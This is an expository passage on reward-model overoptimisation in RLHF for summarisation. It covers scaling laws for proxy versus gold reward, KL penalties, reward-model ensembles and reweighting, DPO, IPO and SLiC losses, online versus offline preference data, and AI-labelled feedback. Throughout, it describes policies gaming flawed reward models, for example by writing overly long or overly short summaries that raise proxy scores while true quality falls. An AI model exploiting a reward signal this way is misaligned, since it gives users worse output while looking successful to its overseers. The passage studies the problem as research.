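Optimising too hard fails partly because the reward model has to score text unlike anything it was trained on. The early reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, only about 2,600 of which included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy had moved just 1.8 nats from its baseline. The most heavily optimised summaries in the data were the best of 63, a move of 3.2 nats, so at 250 nats the reward model was scoring a kind of writing that no labeller had judged.

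Even unlimited comparisons of the baseline's summaries would not fully solve this, because the reward model that fits them best is generally not the best one for the new policy's summaries. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the network can't represent human preferences exactly, it has to make errors somewhere, and training concentrates the errors in the kinds of summaries the baseline rarely writes. The new policy then writes more summaries of those kinds.

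One example of over-optimisation uses a policy that chooses points on a plane and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate where the policy started. As the policy moved away, the reward model became less accurate, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

A reward model can also learn false cues, such as length, which lead to errors even on familiar text and do more harm on unfamiliar text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that if longer answers were always better in the training data, nothing in that data teaches the reward model to stop rewarding length once answers become tedious.

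Random error has a milder effect. Suppose that the reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings this much true quality on average:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has half the variance of the quality, each extra point of score corresponds to an expected gain in quality of 1/1.5, or two thirds of a point. The score overstates the improvement, but true quality never falls. Something else must therefore cause a curve to turn downwards, and Gao and colleagues think it is mainly text unlike the reward model's training data.

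In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show that the comparisons do little to determine how a reward model scores such text. They trained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch, identical except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each copy into five reward models, again with different seeds. They did all of this at three model sizes. On held-out TL;DR comparisons, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. For the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

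When two reward models built on different copies of T5 each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Each also scored its own picks much higher than the other reward models did. During reinforcement learning, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak, because the policy was adapting to the peculiarities of one reward model.

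### A law for the peak

Tracing these curves precisely with human labellers would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold scores to check whether the answers had really improved.

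The tasks were general instructions rather than summaries. The researchers found that gold scores followed simple formulas when they measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it.

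For best-of-N, the curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Take invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16:

| Samples drawn (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.96 |

Six samples give almost two thirds of the possible gain. Going from 150 samples to 22,000 takes about 150 times the work and achieves nothing, because the gain peaks in between and then falls back, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

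The formula also shows how much a better reward model helps. If α stays the same and β halves, the peak is twice as high and occurs at twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of β, and the trend was smooth enough to predict the peak for each size.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 4.1, or about 16 nats, and the gain is again about 1. These numbers are invented too, but reinforcement learning did use more KL divergence than best-of-N in the experiments, both to improve and to overoptimise. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two different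 methods have optimised.

The best-of-N formula is well supported within this set-up. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and they say it probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

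With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times did not help. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. It did not exploit the reward model any more than the smaller policy did, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

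### What the KL penalty does and doesn't do

The standard protection against overoptimisation is a penalty for moving away from the baseline. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty slowed this movement but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the baseline. It did raise the proxy score, which widened the gap between apparent and real improvement. The penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early, and the researchers left it out of all their other experiments. They warn that its effect may depend on the training settings.

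The KL penalty can still be useful, since a policy that stops at 10 nats will write differently from one that has gone to 250. But someone has to decide where to stop, and the reward model's score doesn't show where summary quality peaks. Stiennon and colleagues used labellers' judgements to find the peak.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a weak penalty is especially dangerous when the reward model makes large errors. The loss from using the best policy for the flawed reward, instead of the best policy for the true one, grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with the inverse of the penalty strength. This is because the formula for the best policy contains the exponential of the score divided by the penalty strength. If the reward model overrates one summary by 0.1 and the penalty strength is 0.05, the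 best policy writes that summary about 7.4 (e²) times too often relative to accurately scored ones. Halving the penalty strength to 0.025 raises this to about 55 (e⁴) times.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence, and compared real methods with this limit on a summarisation task. Best-of-N came close. PPO and GRPO fell well short, as did direct preference optimisation, which can also overoptimise. But best-of-N's efficiency doesn't protect it from overoptimisation, because a method that raises a flawed score sooner can also reach the peak in true quality sooner.

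### How far the comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the attainable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy has not yet used all the information in the comparisons. If log M is smaller, moving further from the baseline cannot help, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best.

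The logarithm comes from selecting the best of many candidates. For large n, the best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log n) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can at most identify the best of 2M. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less to the best one's lead over the average than the increase before it.

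Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Similarly, each doubling of the data adds about the same small amount to the accuracy of reward models on summaries.

The full upper bound is σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In this example, if p is 1, the bound rises from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, a factor of about 1.4. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant, it rises from 2.5σ to 4.5σ, a factor of 1.8. More data therefore raises the bound by a larger factor when each comparison applies to few prompts.

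The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that every answer has its own true reward, drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and that whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows nothing about the rewards or about which answers a future prompt will need. Because the rewards are independent, comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise, and those trained on Reddit summaries could judge summaries and posts they had never seen. The theory represents this generalisation only crudely, through p.

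Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula on real models. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from them. For each proxy, the researchers tried best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, this is how well different formulas for the peak fitted the results (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit):

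| Peak grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better, by a small but statistically significant margin. When the researchers added realistic noise to the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

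Each prompt in the test contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The researchers leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

The theory suggests letting K grow with log(pM). For the 65,000 comparisons from 2020, with p = 1, log(pM) is about 11 nats, not far from the 14 nats that the larger policy used. This comparison is rough because PPO gets less reward per nat than the theory's ideal policy. The bound also predicts that the gain levels off rather than falls, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm a policy does when it is optimised too hard.

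### Combining several reward models

If reward models trained on the same comparisons have different flaws, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, combining their scores by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score when the models disagree.

For example, suppose that five reward models score a bad summary 2.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.2. A policy trained on the first model's scores would learn to write more summaries like this one. The mean of the five scores is 0.4, the median is 0.1, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −0.4, so each way of combining them removes most or all of the false reward.

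Each reward model can shift all its scores for a post by its own constant, so one model's 2.0 could mean the same as another's 0.1, and the median of their scores would be meaningless. To put the models on a common scale, the researchers added a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Ensembles did better than single reward models, both for choosing among samples and for reinforcement learning. Ensembles built on five separately trained copies of T5 did better than those that shared one copy and differed only in later training. This matches the earlier finding that reward models built on the same copy tend to make the same errors. The better kind of ensemble takes a lot of compute, because it requires training five language models from scratch.

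Ensembles do not help when all the members make the same mistake. If all five members wrongly score a bad summary close to 2.0, the mean and median are also close to 2.0, and there is little disagreement to penalise. On TL;DR, policies trained with ensembles still wrote summaries that were too wordy. On XSum, a set of BBC news articles, the reward was for factual consistency with the article, and the policies wrote summaries that were too short, since a short summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

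Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble approaches one trained on the true reward. They also prove that adding members does not remove errors that all the members share. When the comparisons favour long summaries, every reward model that learns from them is likely to share that bias.

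### Retraining on the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep a single reward model accurate as the policy moves. Their method uses no new labels. It takes the comparisons that people have already made and gives more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. A pair of summaries y₁ and y₂ gets this weight:

w = [π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x)] / [π_SFT(y₁|x) π_SFT(y₂|x)]

If both summaries are now twice as likely as they were under the supervised baseline, the pair counts four times as much. The researchers train a policy, retrain the reward model with the new weights, and continue training the policy with the new reward model. They also reset the value network and start measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the baseline. They then repeat the process.

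The table shows how often the summaries beat the TL;DR references after three rounds. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results.

| Policy | Supervised baseline | Standard reinforcement learning | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
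| Pythia, 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |

(Standard training used GRPO for the largest model and PPO for the others.)

Only the first row averages several runs. The 28-point gain in the third row is probably partly due to an unlucky run of standard training, which did worse there than with the much smaller Pythia model. When GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled and judged the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

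It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the reweighting. In a single-run test, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. PPO with the original reward model, but with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy, won 67.5%, achieving about two thirds of the improvement. The raw weights also vary so widely that a few pairs would dominate training, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. At that setting, a pair that has become a million times as likely counts at most about 1.4% more than before, so the retrained reward models learned from almost the same data as the original.

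Reweighting also cannot supply information that the comparisons lack. If no labeller judged a summary ending in "pls halp", there is no such comparison to weight more heavily. The method also requires the probability of the supervised baseline writing each summary in the training data, which rules out comparisons collected from unknown or mixed sources.

### Updating the reward model during training

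*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* goes further and updates the reward model at every step of training. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as extra input. These are the internal values the policy computes as it processes a text, and they change as the policy changes, so they carry information about how the policy has changed. To limit the extra computation, R2M freezes most of the reward model and trains only the part that reads the hidden states and the final layer that produces the score.

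After each policy update, R2M takes several summaries of the same post and pairs the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. It treats the higher-scored summary as preferred and trains on the pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second term in the loss spreads the scores apart, because the summaries of a post become more alike late in training and their scores tend to bunch together.

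On TL;DR, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO won 75.2% of its comparisons when training used a frozen reward model and 81.0% when it used R2M. With RLOO, which also compares several outputs for the same prompt, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

The gain depended on the hidden states. Without them, updating the reward model's final layer during training reduced the win rate with RLOO to 66.9%, well below the result with a frozen reward model. This is the danger of letting a reward model label its own training data. If it already scores long summaries too highly, it will label them "preferred" more often, and training will strengthen the bias.

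R2M adds no human judgements that could correct such an error. Its reward model's accuracy on a dialogue dataset did rise from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, so the hidden states evidently contain useful information about quality. But R2M also encouraged the policy to move further from its starting point and produce text less like anything people have judged.

### Asking people again

The most direct remedy is to have labellers judge what the optimised policy writes. Before training their final reward models, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons of summaries from three policies trained against the early reward model, including about 4,000 pairs in which both summaries came from a policy 19 nats from the baseline. The final policies ended 14 and 18 nats from their baselines, within the range labellers had already covered, unlike the policy at 250 nats.

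Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of such rounds. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain is:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The new reward models add the term βd log k to the gain. In the earlier example, with β = 0.25 and d = 4.1, two rounds instead of one would add 0.7 to a gain of about 1. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail at some point, because otherwise the gain would grow without limit as the rounds got shorter. With α fixed, new rounds would also not reduce the losses from random error in the scores.

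Each round requires more labelling, and labellers agree less often about the summaries of better policies, which makes the labels harder to get right. Any mistake that labellers make consistently will also appear in the new comparisons. Gao and colleagues could not measure this problem in their experiments because their gold reward model was correct by definition.

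## Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

PPO requires four large networks, one of them a reward model that becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler way to reach the same goal. The method, DPO, trains the policy directly on labellers' comparisons, with almost the same loss used to train a reward model. It takes much less compute than PPO, but its policies can still get worse when training goes too far.

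### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the formula for π*, the policy that would earn the highest possible reward after the KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate the normalising constant Z(x) in practice, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same post. Both scores include the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

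P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π*(A|x) / π_SFT(A|x)] − β log[π*(B|x) / π_SFT(B|x)])

The reward has disappeared from the formula. The last step replaces the unknown best policy π* with the policy in training, π, and looks for the policy that makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y preferred|x) / π_SFT(y preferred|x)] − β log[π(y rejected|x) / π_SFT(y rejected|x)])

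This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_SFT) as the score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward.

Suppose β is 0.5 and training has made the preferred summary 3.3 times as likely as under the baseline (a log-ratio of +1.2) and the rejected one 0.45 times as likely (−0.8). Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.6 and −0.4, a margin of 1.0. This margin implies a 73% probability that the labeller prefers the summary they chose, and the loss is about 0.31. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss on every pair is 0.69.

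Each update raises the probability of the preferred summary and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by β times the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong choice, here 0.5 × 0.27, or 0.13. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.37. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

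In principle, DPO can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, you can turn any reward function into an implicit reward by adding a suitable constant for each post to all of that post's scores. This doesn't change the predicted choices or the best policy.

DPO needs only the policy and the baseline in memory, and the policy doesn't have to generate summaries during training. DPO can also train on comparisons of summaries from any model, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts as an advantage. The same paper warns that a lower loss does not guarantee a higher reward.

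### Hinge and squared losses

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the preferred summary is far enough ahead:

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y preferred|x) + log π(y rejected|x)) − λ log π(y target|x)

The first part is zero once the log probability of the preferred summary exceeds that of the rejected one by δ, which the researchers set to 1. The second part, weighted by λ, is ordinary imitation of a target summary, which keeps the policy close to the baseline without a second copy of the model in memory. The target can be the reference summary or the best of several summaries generated by the baseline.

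Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a squared loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives it as:

loss = (log[π(y preferred|x) / π_SFT(y preferred|x)] − log[π(y rejected|x) / π_SFT(y rejected|x)] − 1/(2τ))²

Training aims for a gap of exactly 1/(2τ) between the two log-ratios, and a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the baseline. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the argument for this change. When people always or nearly always prefer the same summary, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the policy overfits the comparisons and the KL penalty loses its effect. This matters for the Reddit data because most pairs have only one vote, so the preference looks unanimous even when people would be closely divided.

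The table compares the losses when all three use DPO's margin and the target is 1.

| Margin | DPO | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |

At a margin of 3, DPO still pushes slightly for more, the hinge loss does nothing, and the squared loss pulls the margin back.

### The first comparisons with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on TL;DR with the human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project. They started DPO and PPO from the same supervised version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J before fine-tuning, while DPO's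 was much more stable. Training the model only to imitate the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the supervised model.

In a direct comparison of the two methods, people preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 responses, with a margin of error of about six points. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important information better, and 54% of the time when also asked which was more concise. The main results use the second prompt because GPT-4's choices with it agreed better with people's overall. Since GPT-4's result changed with the prompt, the 54% is weak evidence by itself, and the human comparison is more convincing.

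On CNN/DM articles, which neither policy had seen in training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the references 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. DPO did not need the extra Reddit posts that PPO was trained on. However, the PPO policy came from an open-source program rather than from OpenAI, and PPO is hard to set up well.

Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing their summaries with those OpenAI had published from its 6-billion-parameter PPO policy. Crowdworkers preferred the summaries from their 770-million-parameter model 66% of the time. Those summaries were longer, at 37 words against 33, and at equal length the two systems were about equally good. This version of SLiC-HF also used a separate 11-billion-parameter model, trained on the human comparisons, to rank samples from the baseline. When an ordinary reward model of the same size did the ranking, the win rate was 56%,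 which was not a statistically significant lead.

### Quality still rises, then falls

The 2023 paper on DPO left open whether the method could overoptimise. Two of its authors, with others, tested this on TL;DR in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

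With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the baseline. With a weak penalty, policies often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the comparisons, and got worse as training continued. In those cases the decline began before the policy had seen most of the examples even once, whereas overfitting usually comes from seeing the same examples too many times.

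The smallest model moved furthest from the baseline, did worst, and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO also kept policies closer to the baseline at the same β, as its squared loss is meant to do.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows than they are for any particular formula.

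Length explains part of what the policies learned. A summary's length alone predicted its implicit reward much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and better for policies that stayed close to the baseline. The researchers suggest that a model that has limited capacity, or must stay close to the baseline, relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred summaries from rejected ones.

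They then added a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Length-adjusted win rates improved, but the hump remained and may have become steeper. The corrected version did worse than the ordinary one where the policy stayed close to the baseline. Length is therefore only one of the features these policies overuse.

The measurements available during training were little help in finding the peak. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting people's choices was closely related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both. Someone training a policy this way still needs to have its summaries judged to know when to stop.

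### Overoptimisation without a reward model to exploit

This decline is puzzling because DPO trains only on summaries that people have judged. A PPO policy can exploit a reward model's errors about new summaries, but DPO uses no model to score new summaries.

In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues propose that this happens because the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. The loss depends on how much more likely the preferred summary has become than the rejected one, but not on how likely either is. In the earlier example, the log-ratios were +1.2 and −0.8. Log-ratios of −3 and −5 would give the same margin of 1.0 and the same loss, although the policy would write the preferred summary only a twentieth as often as the baseline, and the rejected one less than a hundredth as often. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so other summaries must become more likely, and these may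 be ones that nobody has judged.

They give an extreme case with three possible responses. Suppose the baseline writes all three equally often, and two labellers compare the first two and disagree. Any policy that writes those two equally often then minimises the loss. A policy that writes the three responses 50%, 50% and 0% of the time has the same loss as one that writes them 1%, 1% and 98% of the time, even if the third response is nonsense.

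The KL penalty in PPO would discourage the second policy because it applies to whatever the policy writes. DPO's loss uses the baseline only on the summaries in the comparisons. IPO has the same weakness because its squared loss controls the gap between two summaries but not the probability of each, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out.

The implicit reward is also a function of the policy. An ordinary reward model can overrate a strange summary without harm if the policy never writes it, but with DPO, raising a summary's implicit reward also makes the policy more likely to write it.

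The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, the researchers trained a small network to choose among three actions at each of several steps, using a single comparison between two sequences. With all three losses, the network made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison. A real summariser might behave differently, because what it learns from one comparison also affects how it writes other summaries.

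On TL;DR, the probability of the preferred summaries fell during training, but win rates rose at first and declined only later. Some of this fall is probably necessary, because a policy must write the dataset's summaries less often to write better ones more often. The problem is that the comparisons do not determine which outputs become more likely instead.

### Fixed comparisons or fresh samples

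Letting the policy write new summaries during training should reduce this problem, because a judge can then mark down the bad ones. The DPO loss also works with these new samples. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of summaries, a judge chooses between them, and the policy trains on the result. People are too slow and expensive for this, so the judge is usually a reward model or another language model. Training then needs a separate judge again, which removes much of DPO's simplicity.

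The evidence seems to conflict on whether fresh samples are worth the extra work. PPO uses fresh samples, yet DPO with fixed comparisons beat it in the original tests. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) also reports that GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 59% of the time on TL;DR. But these tests change the training algorithm as well as the data, so a badly tuned PPO could lose even if fresh samples were better.

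Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared training on a fixed dataset with training on fresh samples, using the IPO loss for both. In place of human raters, a preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled OpenAI's summary comparisons and judged the finished policies. One policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled comparisons. Another trained on its own fresh summaries, labelled by a second preference model that had been trained on the same comparisons. Both policies eventually overoptimised, but the one trained on fresh summaries wrote better summaries at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak quality. The same was true on three dialogue datasets, though the difference in peaks was smaller on two of them.

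The researchers then tried to improve the fixed data. They saved every pair from a run with fresh samples, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. Despite having the same examples as the successful policy, the new one did little better on summaries than the policy trained on the original comparisons. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples have to be roughly, but not exactly, up to date. Training on pairs from a finished, high-quality policy didn't work well either. The fixed-data policies wrote worse summaries than the policies trained on fresh samples, even though they were better at predicting which of two summaries the 11-billion-parameter model would prefer. Their accuracy was 60% to 70%, compared with less than 50% for the fresh-sample policies.

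Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found the same gap with DPO. They trained a reward model on the TL;DR comparisons, drew 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. With the same starting model, settings and number of training steps, training on the new pairs raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed about the same when they used only part of the comparisons.

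In theory, training directly on comparisons should work as well as training with a separate reward model. The reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the same comparisons, so its labels cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

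Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and training on fresh samples then searches only for policies that score well under that rule, whereas DPO has to learn to write well directly from the comparisons. Separate reward models predicted held-out choices more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, which supports this explanation.

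If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. The researchers tested this with summaries of only two words, and fresh samples improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which counts words shared with the reference in the same order. A model would need to know the reference to judge by that measure, so it could simply write the reference out. Fresh samples brought no improvement in this test.

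These results fit the explanation well, but both tasks are far from ordinary summarising and differ from it in other ways. The evidence from reward model size is less convincing. Swamy and colleagues found that small reward models chose among samples almost as well as large ones, and took this as a sign that judging summaries is simple, but larger reward models were clearly more accurate in OpenAI's 2020 experiments.

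Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a different explanation. Comparisons are most useful when they include summaries like those the best policy would write, which the baseline may rarely produce. Each round of fresh samples moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next round's comparisons are more informative. For a simplified class of policies, the researchers prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round until it reaches a floor set by the number of comparisons per round. With fixed data from the baseline, cutting the error to a tenth of its size can take a hundred times as many comparisons.

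This is consistent with the argument that fresh samples add no information. That argument applies when a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels the samples, whereas Kim and colleagues assume a judge with access to people's true preferences, so every new label adds information.

They also tested DPO on TL;DR with a small Pythia policy and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. One version generated and trained on new pairs in each of five rounds, while the other made five passes over the pairs from the first round. GPT-5 mini compared both with the supervised baseline, and the researchers averaged five runs. The version with new pairs kept improving, while the other levelled off and even got worse after its first pass. Because the version with new pairs also trained on five times as many different pairs, the experiment does not separate the benefit of up-to-date samples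 from that of more varied data.

A less demanding compromise is to have the policy write one batch of summaries before training, label them, and mix them with existing comparisons. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) takes this approach because it needs no judge during training. Tang and colleagues' results give it some support. The change that most reliably improved training on fixed data was to use samples close to what the starting policy would write. Zhao and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. Their summaries kept getting longer when they trained directly on OpenAI's comparisons, which came from other models, but settled at a stable length when they trained on ranked samples from their own baseline.

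## Feedback from AI models and feedback in words

People are too slow and expensive to judge every summary a policy writes during training, so some researchers have had AI models compare the summaries instead. Others have asked people for written comments, or rewarded particular qualities such as faithfulness to the source.

### Comparisons made by a model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test on summaries in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used PaLM 2, a general Google language model, as the labeller. The prompt contained a Reddit post, two summaries and instructions like those for human labellers. PaLM 2 first explained which summary was better, considering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers then added this explanation to the prompt and recorded the probabilities that the next token would be "1" or "2", which gave them a graded label, such as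 60% to 40%, instead of only a choice of one summary.

The order of the summaries affected which one the model chose. When the researchers swapped them, the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which stops the bias from favouring either summary. But if the model gives 80% to whichever summary comes first, each summary gets 80% in one order and 20% in the other, and the averaged label of 50% doesn't show which is better.

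The largest model's labels matched human choices 78% of the time, and the smallest model's 63%. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with agreement rates of 73% to 77% among people in OpenAI's 2020 project. But they tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, which are probably easier to judge, so the comparison favours the model. Asking the model for an explanation raised agreement slightly, while adding eight worked examples to the prompt lowered it to 70%.

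The researchers then trained one reward model on PaLM 2's labels and another on the original human labels, and used each to train a policy. For each post, three people ranked the policies' summaries without ties.

| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against supervised baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Human feedback against supervised baseline | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |

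People liked the policy trained with AI labels as much as the one trained with human labels. This is surprising because the reward model trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels, at 74% against 79%. It is another case in which a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trained. Length accounted for more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline. Training on both kinds of label together did no better than training on human labels alone. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

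Even the smallest PaLM 2, the same size as the policy, was a useful labeller. The policy trained on its comparisons beat the baseline 68% of the time. The researchers got a better result by dropping the reward model and having the same small labeller score each new summary from 1 to 10. The reward was the average score, weighted by the probability the labeller gave to each number. If it gave 6 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the reward would be 7. This policy beat the baseline 74% of the time and the first policy 60% of the time. One likely reason is that the labeller scores the current policy's summaries directly, whereas a reward model has learned only from older ones.

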